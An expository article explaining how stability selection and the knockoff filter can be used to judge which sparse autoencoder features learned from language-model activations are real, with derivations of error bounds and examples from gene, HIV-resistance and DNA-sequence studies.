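# Stability selection and knockoffs for telling real learned features from spurious ones

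## Learned features and what it means for one to be real

Stability selection and the knockoff filter are statistical methods for choosing variables. A researcher starts with a long list of candidates, such as the activity levels of thousands of genes, and an outcome, such as a disease. Either method returns a short list of variables that seem to matter for the outcome and limits how many wrong entries the list contains on average.

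People who study the inner workings of neural networks now have a similar long list to sort through. They train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on a language model's internal activity and get thousands or even millions of "features". Many of these seem to track something a person can name. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Some features may reflect how the network works, and others may be accidents of the training run or of the search that found them. Stability selection and knockoffs are meant to tell these apart.

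### What a sparse autoencoder does

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. Individual activations are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. If this is right, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and the task is to find the directions in that set.

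An SAE attempts this in two steps. The encoder multiplies the activation vector $x$ by a matrix, adds a constant to each entry, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The result has one entry per feature, usually many more entries than $x$ itself. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ from the few entries that are not zero:

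$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. A feature is therefore a direction together with an activation on each input, and all the directions of one SAE make up its dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, averaged over many tokens. Templeton and colleagues used

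$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, grows with the total activation, so training favors solutions that use few features at a time, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Training uses no labels. The largest of their three SAEs had about 34 million features, and in all three fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

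That average is the sparsity level, or L0. Four common versions of the SAE reach it in different ways. The oldest uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and relies on the penalty to make the activations sparser. L0 then depends on $\lambda$, and the penalty also shrinks the activations of features that should be strongly active. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) dropped the penalty and kept only the $k$ largest activations on each token. In this version, called TopK, the researcher chooses L0 directly. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead kept the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, and some tokens then had a single active feature while others had more than 80. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) applied JumpReLU to SAEs. JumpReLU gives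 each feature its own learned threshold and sets any activation below it to zero. The penalty in this version counts the active features instead of adding up their sizes, which avoids the shrinkage, but the researcher must again tune $\lambda$ to reach a given L0.

Suppose the encoder gives four features the raw scores 5, 2, 0.3 and −1 on one token, and 1.5, 0.2, −2 and −3 on another. ReLU keeps all five positive scores. TopK with $k = 1$ keeps the 5 and the 1.5. BatchTopK with $k = 1$ keeps the 5 and the 2, so the second token has no active features. JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 keeps the 5, the 2 and the 1.5.

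A low loss does not show that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the right directions. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a direction for every possible vector, but it would reveal no structure. Researchers therefore have to judge individually whether each feature is real, and there are a great many features.

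### False findings in large numbers

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, describes a researcher looking for the features that track positive or negative sentiment in an SAE with 32,000 features. Even if none of them does, testing each feature at the 5 percent level would produce, on average, 32,000 × 0.05 = 1,600 false positives.

Suppose that 300 features track sentiment and that the test catches every one. About 1,585 of the other 31,700 also pass, so roughly 84 percent of the list is wrong. The researcher could demand much stronger evidence, for instance by dividing the 5 percent threshold by 32,000. This lowers the expected number of false findings to at most 0.05, but it also discards many features whose association with sentiment is real but modest.

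Statisticians have several ways to express how wrong such a list is, and Hofner, Boccuto and Göker (2014), in *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations*, define the common ones side by side. Call a feature null if the claim under test is false for it. Let $R$ be the number of features that the researcher reports and $V$ the number of null features among them. Then

$$\text{PFER} = E(V), \qquad \text{FDR} = E(V/R)$$

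where $E$ is the expected value and the ratio counts as zero when the list is empty. The per-family error rate (PFER) is thus an expected number of mistakes, and the false discovery rate (FDR) an expected share. In the example with 300 genuine features the PFER is 1,585 and the FDR about 0.84. Two false discoveries are a disaster in a list of four and hardly matter in a list of two hundred; the PFER is the same in both cases, while the FDR falls from 50 percent to 1 percent.

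The original bound for stability selection, from Meinshausen and Bühlmann's *Stability Selection* (2008), limits the per-family error rate (PFER), which is the expected number of false selections. The knockoff filter controls the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected proportion of selections that are false. Both rates are averages over imagined repetitions of the whole study, so a procedure with an FDR of 10 percent can easily produce a single list in which more than 10 percent of the selected features are false.

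### Four claims behind one word

These rates are meaningful only once we define what makes a feature null. The definition is fairly clear for genes and a disease but not for SAE features, because researchers make at least four different claims when they call a feature "real".

Enkhbayar claims that a feature is associated with a label, in this case the sentiment of a film review, so a null feature is one whose activation is unrelated to the label. Gao and colleagues measured something similar with 61 yes-or-no classification tasks. For each task, they tried to predict the answer from one feature at a time and kept the best feature's score. Passing such a test shows that the activations contain the information and that the SAE has captured it in a single feature. It doesn't show whether the language model uses that information.

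A different claim is that the feature reappears when someone retrains the SAE. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, and SAEs that differ only in their seed can learn substantially different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, count a feature as reappearing if the new SAE has a decoder direction whose cosine with the old one is at least 0.7. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. The feature's reappearance rate is the share of retrained SAEs in which it reappears. They warn that a feature that looks interpretable may not be reproducible, since automatic methods produce plausible descriptions even for networks with random weights.

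Another claim is that the network's output depends on the feature. Researchers test this by removing the feature's contribution from the activations (ablation) or turning it up (steering), then running the rest of the model to see what changes. Templeton and colleagues look for evidence of this separately from evidence that a concept is present in the text when the feature is active. They are right to, since a feature can be active without having much effect on the output. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) studied models of artificial languages with exact grammars and found that most features had no causal effect on the computation.

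The most ambitious claim about a feature is that it matches one of the factors that actually make up the activations. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) point out in *SynthSAEBench*, nobody knows what these factors are in a language model, so testing the claim requires synthetic data. The researcher picks a set of directions, creates each synthetic activation by adding up a few of them chosen at random, trains an SAE on the results, and checks whether its decoder directions align with the original ones.

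Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using 3,200 true directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity level. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67 percent of the variance in the data, which many people would have taken as a decent sign. When some directions were far more common than others, as seems to be the case in practice, TopK recovered 43 percent and the other three versions recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them the most frequent directions.

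The setup is crude, with independent directions packed tightly into few dimensions. SynthSAEBench is closer to what people expect of language. It has 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies in which "dog" can be active only if "animal" is. None of the SAE versions that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried was perfect there either. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same 16,384 directions to check popular quality scores against true quality, which can be measured only in a synthetic model, where the truth is known.

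The idea of a true factor remains hypothetical for real networks, but it can be made precise. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed set, that the directions are distinct enough to be recovered from the sum, and that the combinations are varied enough. They call these directions atomic features. Under these assumptions, they prove that any smaller dictionary that reproduces the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many directions at once. They also prove, under further conditions, that a dictionary too small to hold all the atomic features will pick up the most common ones first, provided its loss is close to the best possible. They acknowledge that the theorems cannot settle whether language models have atomic features. The theorems also don't cover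 the SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, which had room for every true direction but still reconstructed the data far from perfectly.

One of these claims can be true of a feature while another is false. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in layer 8 of Google's Gemma 2 that responds to the word "primary" in its various spellings. Arad and colleagues projected the feature's decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary and listed the 20 tokens it points to most strongly. Of the tokens that activated the feature most, 82 percent were on that list. The feature would very likely count as real in a test for association with the label "this word is *primary*". They then turned the feature up while the model continued a neutral phrase, and measured how much more probable the listed tokens became. The score was 0.000005, which is practically zero. At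 medium strength the model went on writing ordinary sentences, and at high strength it broke down into repeating "school". A feature in layer 22 showed the opposite pattern. Its direction had hardly any relation to the tokens that activate it, but turning it up pushed the model strongly towards writing about hair. Judging by these two scores, the "primary" feature detects a word but does little to make the model produce it. The steering score covers only one list of tokens, however, so the feature may still affect the output in a way that an ablation would reveal.

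### Candidates that did not exist beforehand

Whichever of the four claims is meant, the main difficulty is that stability selection and the knockoff filter choose among variables fixed in advance, while an SAE's features are produced by a particular training run on particular activations. Gene 17 is the same gene in every patient and every subsample of patients, so it makes sense to count how often a method selects it, or to build a synthetic copy of it. If an SAE is retrained with another seed, the new feature 17 is unrelated to the old one, whose nearest counterpart may be anywhere in the new dictionary or missing.

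This invites what statisticians call double dipping, which *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) describes as using the same data to select a question and to answer it. Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*. They simulated 500 cells with five genes each, drawing every count from the same distribution so that there were no real groups. They then used a clustering algorithm to divide the cells into two groups and tested each gene for a difference between them. All five p-values were small because the algorithm had made the groups as different as possible and the test did not account for that. Setting aside half the cells for the test does not fix the problem here, because assigning those cells to groups still uses the gene counts being tested.

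SAEs are in a somewhat better position when the claim is about a label, because training does not normally use the labels. A researcher can freeze the dictionary and then test its features against labels on fresh text. Enkhbayar uses a frozen dictionary of this kind. Freezing the dictionary fixes the candidates, so a statistical guarantee can apply if its other assumptions hold. The guarantee covers only that dictionary, and does not establish whether a second training run would have produced the same candidates. The earlier problem also returns if someone uses labelled examples to pick promising features and then tests them on those same examples.

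False discoveries are hard to count when the claim is about the directions themselves. Taeb, Shah and Chandrasekaran (2018) discuss this problem in *False Discovery and Its Control in Low-Rank Estimation*, for matrices whose structure a few directions can describe. A gene either belongs to the true set or it doesn't, but a learned direction almost never matches a true one exactly, so on a strict count every discovery is false. Accepting any direction within a certain angle of a true one avoids this, but a small change in the cutoff can then change the count a great deal. SAE research has no agreed cutoff. Gerasimov and colleagues accept a cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees, while Korznikov and colleagues' figure of 3 directions in 3,200 uses 0.8, about 37 degrees.

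Taeb and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a graded one based on the angles between the estimated and the true subspace (the set of all weighted sums of the directions). This reduces to the ordinary count when the variables are fixed. They also extend stability selection accordingly. The solution does not carry over directly to SAEs, because an SAE's dictionary normally has far more directions than the activations have dimensions. The directions therefore usually span the whole space, and almost any two dictionaries would agree perfectly if compared by their spans.

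## Stability selection: keeping what most subsamples choose

A sparse method's shortlist can change a good deal with its settings and with the particular data sample, even when the set of candidates is fixed. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann illustrate this with a bacterium that makes riboflavin (vitamin B2). They had the riboflavin production rate and the activity of 4,088 genes for each of 115 samples, and wanted to know which genes matter for the rate.

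A common tool for this is the lasso, a linear regression that chooses its coefficients $\beta$ to minimize

$$\|y - X\beta\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k |\beta_k|$$

where $y$ holds the production rates and $X$ the gene activities. The penalty resembles the L1 penalty of an SAE. A large $\lambda$ sets nearly every coefficient to exactly zero, and as $\lambda$ falls, more genes enter the model.

Nobody knew which genes were truly relevant, so Meinshausen and Bühlmann made most of them irrelevant. They left intact 6 genes picked at random from the 200 most strongly associated with the production rate, and shuffled the other 4,082 across the samples to break any link with the rate. They used the same shuffle for all 4,082, so these genes kept their correlations with one another. Three of the six intact genes stood out clearly as $\lambda$ fell, but the other three were hard to distinguish from the shuffled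 ones. Any $\lambda$ small enough to admit all six also admitted many shuffled genes. Cross-validation, which picks the $\lambda$ that predicts best on held-out data, admitted 14 shuffled genes.

The results improved when they ran the lasso on many random halves of the data and counted how often it selected each gene. The first four genes to stand out were all intact, and the exact value of $\lambda$ mattered much less.

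### The algorithm and its first error bound

The method wraps around any procedure that returns a subset of the variables. In the version that Hofner and colleagues set out, the researcher fixes two numbers in advance, $q$ and a threshold $\pi$ between 0.5 and 1, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw half of the observations at random, without replacement.
2. Run the selector on that half until it has selected $q$ variables.
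3. Repeat both steps about 100 times.
4. Compute each variable's selection frequency, the share of the half-samples on which the selector picked it.
5. Keep every variable whose selection frequency is at least $\pi$.

The researcher can also run the selector at several values of $\lambda$ on each half. Each variable is then judged by its highest selection frequency across those values, and $q$ becomes the average number of variables selected at at least one of them. Selections can also be counted over other sources of randomness, as in derandomized knockoffs, which repeat the knockoff filter with fresh synthetic copies.

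Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that with $p$ candidate variables the expected number of false selections, $E(V)$, satisfies

$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}$$

Their proof requires two assumptions. The first, a mild one, is that the selector does no worse than random guessing, meaning that it picks relevant variables at least as readily as null ones. The second is that the null variables are exchangeable, so swapping any of them would not change the distribution of selections. In practice, as Hofner and colleagues explain, every null variable must have the same chance of selection, for instance because all are equally correlated with the relevant ones.

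Real data will rarely satisfy the exchangeability assumption, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede is stronger than one would wish. They tested the bound on two real genetic datasets with simulated outcomes, where exchangeability most likely failed, and the number of false selections still stayed close to the intended level.

One of Meinshausen and Bühlmann's simulations has 200 variables, of which only the first two affect the outcome. The third has no effect but is correlated with both. When those correlations exceed 0.5, the lasso cannot select the first two without also selecting the third. Subsampling alone does little to fix this, since the lasso tends to repeat the error on every half-sized subsample. Meinshausen and Bühlmann therefore added the randomized lasso, which raises the penalty on each variable by a random factor in every run. It picked the third variable much less often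 and still picked the first two nearly every time. In the riboflavin data, the randomized lasso put all six intact genes ahead of every shuffled one.

### Pairs of halves with no data in common

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions by changing the subsampling and the quantity they bounded. They split the data at random into two non-overlapping halves, run the selector on each, and repeat this with $B$ random splits. Their proof works for any number of these pairs, even one, whereas the original proof required every possible half-sample, of which there are 6,435 with just 15 observations.

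Let $p_k$ be the probability that the selector picks variable $k$ on a sample of half size. For one pair of halves, let $a$ be 1 if the selector picks $k$ on the first half and 0 if it doesn't, and define $b$ in the same way for the second. The product $(1-a)(1-b)$ is never negative, which rearranges to $a + b \le 1 + ab$. Averaging this over all pairs gives

$$2\hat\Pi_k \le 1 + \tilde\Pi_k$$

where $\hat\Pi_k$ is the selection frequency of $k$ and $\tilde\Pi_k$ is the share of pairs in which the selector picked $k$ on both halves. A variable that reaches a threshold of $\pi$ must therefore have $\tilde\Pi_k \ge 2\pi - 1$. With $\pi = 0.9$, both halves must agree on it in at least 80 percent of the pairs.

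Such agreement is unlikely for a variable that the selector seldom picks. The two halves share no observations, so if the observations are independent, the two selections are independent too. The probability that both include $k$ is then $p_k^2$, and this is also the expected value of $\tilde\Pi_k$. Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative and has mean $m$ reaches a level $t$ with probability at most $m/t$. Hence

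$$P(\hat\Pi_k \ge \pi) \le P(\tilde\Pi_k \ge 2\pi - 1) \le \frac{p_k^2}{2\pi - 1}$$

It remains to add these probabilities up over the rarely selected variables. Let $L_\theta$ be the set of variables with $p_k \le \theta$. The expected number of them on the final list is at most

$$\sum_{k \in L_\theta} \frac{p_k^2}{2\pi - 1} \;\le\; \frac{\theta}{2\pi - 1} \sum_{k \in L_\theta} p_k \;\le\; \frac{\theta\, q}{2\pi - 1}$$

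The first inequality replaces one factor $p_k$ by its upper limit $\theta$. The second holds because the $p_k$ of all variables add up to $q$, the expected number of selections per run. If we set $\theta = q/p$, the average selection rate, we get $q^2/((2\pi-1)p)$ again.

The formula is unchanged, but it now limits the expected number of listed variables that the selector rarely picks when run on half the data. Shah and Samworth leave noise out of the bound and argue that defining it precisely would not help. Stability selection depends entirely on its selector, so it can at best keep what the selector picks often and drop what it picks rarely. If both of the earlier assumptions hold, every null variable has a below-average selection rate, and the bound limits false selections as before.

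Hofner and colleagues suggest that a null variable with an above-average selection rate must be so closely tied to the relevant variables that it is hard to think of it as noise. That seems fair if the aim is prediction. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to know which SAE features the language model uses, because a feature that merely accompanies the important one can be just as stable. The third variable in the 200-variable simulation is an example.

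The derivation also requires independent observations, and $k$ must refer to the same variable in both halves. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so a researcher using the derivation with SAEs would have to split the data by text. Because of the requirement on $k$, the bound does not apply to how often a feature reappears across retrained SAEs.

### What the bound allows with 512 candidates

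Suppose a researcher has 512 frozen features and a threshold of 0.9. If the selector picks 20 features per half-sample, the bound is $20^2 / (0.8 \times 512) \approx 0.98$, or about one rarely selected feature on the final list. If it picks 129, roughly six times as many, the bound rises to about 41 because it grows with the square of the number picked.

| | $q = 20$ | $q = 129$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average selection rate, $q/p$ | 3.9% | 25.2% |
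| Most features that can reach the threshold | 22 | 143 |
| Bound on rarely selected features kept | 0.98 | 40.6 |
| Same bound if $\tilde\Pi_k$ has a single-peaked distribution (50 pairs) | 0.34 | 14.0 |

The selection frequencies add up to $q$, so at most $q/0.9$ features can reach 0.9, which gives the second row. A bound of 41 would be tolerable on a list of 143 features but useless on a list of 40. A stricter threshold hardly helps, because the bound for $q = 129$ would still be 32.5 even if the researcher kept only features that the selector picked on every half-sample.

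Hofner and colleagues recommend fixing the threshold and the number of errors one can accept, then solving for $q$. With a threshold of 0.9, the bound is at most 1 when $q$ is at most $\sqrt{0.8\,p}$, which is about 20 for 512 candidates and 57 for the 4,088 genes. They also warn against making $q$ too small, since the selector then cannot include all the relevant variables.

A larger pool of candidates makes the bound look better than it is. The same 129 selections from 32,000 features would give a bound of only 0.65, but that bound covers only features that the selector picks less often than the average rate of 0.4 percent. To cover every feature with a selection rate of up to 5 percent, we have to set $\theta = 0.05$, which raises the bound to $0.05 \times 129 / 0.8$, or about 8.

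The last row of the table comes from a refinement by Shah and Samworth. Markov's inequality is exact only in the unusual case where $\tilde\Pi_k$ is always either 0 or exactly $2\pi - 1$. In their simulations, the distribution for rarely selected variables had a single peak and a smoothly falling tail. Assuming a single peak cuts the bound to about a third at this threshold. A stronger assumption about the shape of the tail cuts it further, but that assumption may fail when the number of pairs is large, so they recommend 50 pairs. In the simulations they report, this sharpest bound failed only once, when the expected number of rarely selected variables chosen was 1.034 and the limit was 1.

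Their colon cancer example, with 62 tissue samples and 1,908 genes, shows how much this matters in practice. They allowed at most 0.5 rarely selected genes and set $q = 8$. With the original bound, stability selection kept 1.1 genes on average, and a classifier built on them mislabelled about 22 percent of the tissue samples. With the sharpest bound, it kept 5.1 genes, and the error fell to about 16 percent. For comparison, calling every sample a tumor would have been wrong 33 percent of the time.

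All these bounds limit the number of wrongly selected variables. Shah and Samworth also bound the number of often-selected variables that the method leaves out, but only for thresholds below one half. The bound derived above needs a threshold above one half, so a researcher who wants both guarantees has to use the sharpest bound, which also covers lower thresholds but requires an assumption about the tail.

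### Near-duplicates split the vote

Omissions become a serious problem when two variables carry almost the same information. The lasso usually selects only one of them, and which one depends on small chance differences in the data. Statisticians call this vote splitting, because each variable then has a selection frequency of about one half and neither reaches a threshold of 0.9, even if the lasso selects one or the other every time.

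Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, were apparently the first to prove that the lasso behaves this way. In their model, the outcome depends on a strong hidden factor and a weaker observed variable. The researcher also observes two proxies for the hidden factor, each equal to the factor plus a little noise. As $\lambda$ falls, one of the two proxies is selected first, and each is equally likely to be first. With high probability, the weaker variable is selected next, before the other proxy, because the first proxy already explains nearly everything the second could. With $m$ proxies instead of two, each proxy's selection frequency tends towards $1/m$.

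They also simulated 200 observations of 100 variables: 10 proxies for a hidden factor, 10 variables with weak effects of their own, and 80 null variables. On its own, each proxy predicted the outcome better than any non-proxy variable. Yet stability selection ranked the proxies below many of the weak variables, and for most model sizes its predictions were worse than the plain lasso's.

Their remedy is to count selections of clusters of similar variables. A cluster counts as selected whenever the selector picks at least one of its members, and if the cluster passes the threshold, a weighted average of its members represents it in later analysis. The same error bounds apply, with clusters in place of variables. But the researcher has to supply the clusters or estimate them first, and a wrong grouping gives wrong frequencies. Clusters also don't capture every kind of redundancy, since a variable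 may be almost exactly the sum of three others without being a near-duplicate of any of them.

### Counting what the selected variables span

*Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (Zhang, Bien and Taeb, 2025) avoids grouping variables in advance. It begins with four genes from a breast cancer dataset. The correlation is 0.974 between *H3F3A* and *EIF5B*, and 0.994 between *IL1RN* and *IAPP*. A model that uses *H3F3A* and *IL1RN* shares no genes with one that uses *EIF5B* and *IAPP*, but the two make nearly the same predictions.

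To capture this, they treat each variable as a vector with one entry per observation and represent a set of variables by the subspace it spans. Any linear prediction from the set lies in that subspace. The similarity of two sets $S_1$ and $S_2$ is then

$$\tau(S_1, S_2) = \text{trace}(P_{S_1} P_{S_2}) = \sum_j \cos^2\theta_j$$

where $P_S$ is the projection onto the subspace of $S$ and the $\theta_j$ are the principal angles between the two subspaces. For two single variables this is just the squared correlation. If the four genes were otherwise uncorrelated, the two models would have a similarity of about 1.94 out of 2, whereas counting shared genes gives zero.

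The idea comes from Taeb, Shah and Chandrasekaran's work on low-rank estimation, which had already replaced the count of false discoveries with a graded measure. Their version of stability selection averages the projections from all subsamples and looks for a subspace close to this average. That subspace need not correspond to any particular variables. Zhang and colleagues allow only subspaces spanned by actual variables, so their output is still a list of variable names.

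For each direction in the subspace spanned by a set of variables, they compute how much of that direction the selected variables capture on average over the half-samples. They define the set's stability as the lowest of these averages. For uncorrelated variables, this reduces to the smallest selection frequency in the set.

Suppose the selector picks *H3F3A* on half of the subsamples, *EIF5B* on the other half, and no other related gene. Ordinary stability selection gives each gene a frequency of 0.5. On the new measure, *H3F3A* scores 1 when the selector picks it and $0.974^2 \approx 0.95$ when the selector picks its near-duplicate, so it averages about 0.97, as does *EIF5B*. The two together score $(1 - 0.974)/2 = 0.013$, because the direction in which they differ is almost absent from the selections. Either gene can therefore pass, but the same model cannot include both.

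The algorithm, feature subspace stability selection, builds a model by adding one variable at a time as long as the stability of the whole set stays above the threshold. It chooses at random among the permitted additions, so running it repeatedly produces several interchangeable models. In the four-gene example, these would be the four models that contain one gene from each pair.

In one simulation with a threshold of 0.8, ordinary stability selection kept no variables and had a test error of 17.38. Cluster stability selection kept 8 and had an error of 9.20, and the subspace version kept 12 and had an error of 0.32. But in a second simulation, with 200 variables and each method at its best setting, all three had a test error of 0.19 with the lasso as the selector. The subspace version did better than ordinary stability selection only with a different selector, which searches for the best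 model of a limited size. On the breast cancer data, with that same selector, ordinary stability selection seldom kept any gene, while the subspace version kept more genes and predicted well. Nobody knows which genes are truly relevant, so this result is weak evidence about false selections.

The accompanying error bound supports the method less strongly than the simulations do. It has the form $p(\gamma + b)^2/(2\alpha - 1) + a$, where $\alpha$ is the threshold, $\gamma$ measures how far the selector leans towards null directions, and $a$ and $b$ account for correlation. When the variables are uncorrelated, $a$ and $b$ are zero and the bound reduces to the original kind. When there are near-duplicates, these terms can dominate the bound. If the members of each cluster have a correlation of 0.974 with the variable at its center, $b$ is about 0.45. With 1,111 genes, as in the breast cancer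 data, and a threshold of 0.9, the bound allows more than 280 false selections, which is far more variables than the method would return.

Taeb, Bühlmann and Chandrasekaran proposed a more general framework in 2024, which Zhang and colleagues relate to their own. It arranges the possible models in a partially ordered set, with the empty model at the bottom. One model lies below another if adding to the first can produce the second. The models $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ both lie below $\{a, b\}$, but neither lies below the other. A search starts at the bottom and moves up only if the step brings the model closer, on average, to the models found on the subsamples. Each step may add some false discovery, and the total for the final model is the sum over the steps. The researcher supplies the measure of similarity, so the framework also covers problems where the discoveries are not separate variables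 that can be counted.

Two selected sets can easily span different subspaces here, because each set contains only a few vectors and each vector holds one feature's activations on many texts. The earlier objection to spans, that almost any two SAE dictionaries fill the same space, therefore does not apply. The method still needs a frozen dictionary.

### Features proposed by a language model

Stability selection is also used on machine-generated candidate features. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) works with DNA or RNA sequences that have a yes-or-no label. A language model writes many of the candidate features as short Python functions, one of which might count a certain pair of bases near the start of the sequence. The system fits several kinds of simple model to these candidates, and to features listed without a language model's help, and cuts each model down to ten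 features.

It then repeats the selection on 50 complementary pairs and reports each feature's selection frequency, along with Shah and Samworth's bound at thresholds from 0.55 to 1. The largest task, with almost 500,000 sequences, used only 20 half-samples because of computing time. Saveliev and colleagues point out that the bound is informative with hundreds of candidates but can be uninformative with about ten. At a threshold of 0.9, the bound is about 0.16 if the selector picks 10 of 800 candidates. If it picks 10 of 12, the bound is about 10, which rules out almost nothing.

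Vote splitting is a particular danger here because a language model can easily write the same idea in several ways. SeqMaestro groups features whose rank correlation is at least 0.8 and reports every frequency for both the group and the single feature. One task was to find what distinguishes the stretches of mouse DNA that regain a certain chemical mark first after the cell copies its DNA. Six of the nine interpretable models relied on how often the base C is followed by G, which appeared in eight different forms across them. All eight forms proved reliable, while none of the 800 features that recorded a single base at a single position did.

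The bound is less secure for features that a language model writes. The derivation assumes that the candidates were fixed independently of the data, but the model is given a sample of labelled training sequences before it proposes them, and the half-samples come from the same training and validation data. A feature inspired by a chance pattern may therefore look stable because many of the halves contain that pattern. Saveliev and colleagues guard against this by testing each feature's association with the label on sequences held back from the language model and from every fit. They also repeat the analysis with shuffled labels, where they should find nothing.

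Neither check can catch a property that predicts the label only because of how the dataset was assembled. As Saveliev and colleagues note, such a confounder survives resampling just as a real signal does, and stability within one dataset is weaker evidence than replication in another.

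## The knockoff filter: comparing each variable with a synthetic copy

In *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, Barber and Candès (2014) used their method to look for mutations that make HIV resistant to drugs, a problem where they could check the results against a different kind of study. For one class of drugs, the protease inhibitors, they had 846 virus samples with laboratory measurements of resistance, and 209 mutations that appeared in at least three samples. They analyzed each drug separately, relating the increase in resistance to the presence or absence of each mutation, with a target FDR of 20 percent.

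To check the results, they used lists that other researchers had compiled from patients' treatment histories. The lists contain the mutations that are significantly more common in patients who have taken a class of drugs than in patients who never have. Most of the mutations the knockoff filter selected were at positions on these lists, although the agreement varied by drug.

The filter gives every real variable a synthetic copy, called its knockoff. A mutation's knockoff has the same correlations with the other mutations as the original, but is built without using the resistance measurements. The lasso then fits the outcome with all originals and knockoffs together. A mutation that matters should get a clearly larger coefficient than its knockoff. An irrelevant mutation is equally likely to get a larger or smaller coefficient than its knockoff, so the number of knockoffs that exceed their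 originals by a wide margin estimates how many irrelevant mutations exceed their knockoffs by the same margin.

The copies can't be made by the simpler method of shuffling the samples, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann used with the riboflavin genes, because shuffled copies aren't correlated with the original variables. Barber and Candès show the effect in a simulation with 300 observations of 100 variables, where every pair had a correlation of 0.3 and 30 of the variables affected the outcome. The other 70 tended to enter the lasso early because they were correlated with those 30. The shuffled copies entered late, which made the 70 irrelevant variables look important. With a target FDR of 20 percent, shuffled copies gave an FDR of 45.6 percent and knockoffs gave 12.3 percent.

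### Null given everything else

In a linear model, a variable is null if its true coefficient is zero. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, use a definition that needs no particular model. The variable $X_j$ is null if

$$Y \perp X_j \mid X_{-j}$$

where $Y$ is the outcome and $X_{-j}$ stands for all the other variables. In words, someone who already knows the other variables learns nothing more about the outcome from $X_j$. This agrees with the zero coefficient in linear and logistic regression, as long as no variable can be predicted perfectly from the rest.

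The definition separates relevance from plain association. In the 200-variable lasso simulation, the third variable is correlated with the outcome but null, because the first two fully account for that correlation. Conversely, suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent coin flips and the outcome is 1 when exactly one of them comes up heads. Neither flip is associated with the outcome on its own, but together they determine it, so neither is null.

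If two variables are identical, both are null under this definition, since each adds no information once the other is known. Candès and colleagues give a similar example in which the outcome depends on $X_1 + X_2$ and a third variable equals $X_1 - X_2$. Any two of the three variables determine the third, so all three are null even though the outcome depends on them.

Whether an SAE feature is null therefore depends on the other candidate features. A feature that tracks sentiment well can be relevant in a narrow dictionary but null in a wide one, where other features carry the same information. Relevance in this sense is a stricter criterion than the association with a label described in the first section.

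### Building the copies

Barber and Candès treated the data matrix $X$ as fixed, which is why their version is now called fixed-X. After scaling every column to length one, they compute $\Sigma = X^\top X$, the matrix of inner products between columns, and construct a matrix of knockoffs $\tilde X$ with

$$\tilde X^\top \tilde X = \Sigma, \qquad X^\top \tilde X = \Sigma - \text{diag}(s)$$

The first equation gives the knockoffs the same correlations among themselves as the originals. The second makes the knockoff of variable 1 as correlated with variable 2 as variable 1 itself is. The only exception is the correlation between a variable and its own knockoff, which is $1 - s_j$. A larger $s_j$ makes the two easier to tell apart. This version needs more observations than variables, and it assumes a linear model with Gaussian noise.

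Candès and colleagues removed these restrictions with Model-X knockoffs. They treat the variables as random and assume that the researcher knows their joint distribution. In return, they assume nothing about how the outcome depends on the variables, and there can be more variables than observations. The knockoffs must meet two conditions. The researcher has to construct them without using the outcome, and they must satisfy the swap condition

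$$(X, \tilde X)_{\text{swap}(S)} \overset{d}{=} (X, \tilde X)$$

for every set $S$ of variables. The left side exchanges each variable in $S$ with its knockoff, and $\overset{d}{=}$ means that both sides have the same distribution. With two variables and their two knockoffs, for instance, exchanging the second variable with its knockoff must leave the joint distribution of the four columns unchanged. Nobody who saw only these four columns could tell which member of a pair was the original.

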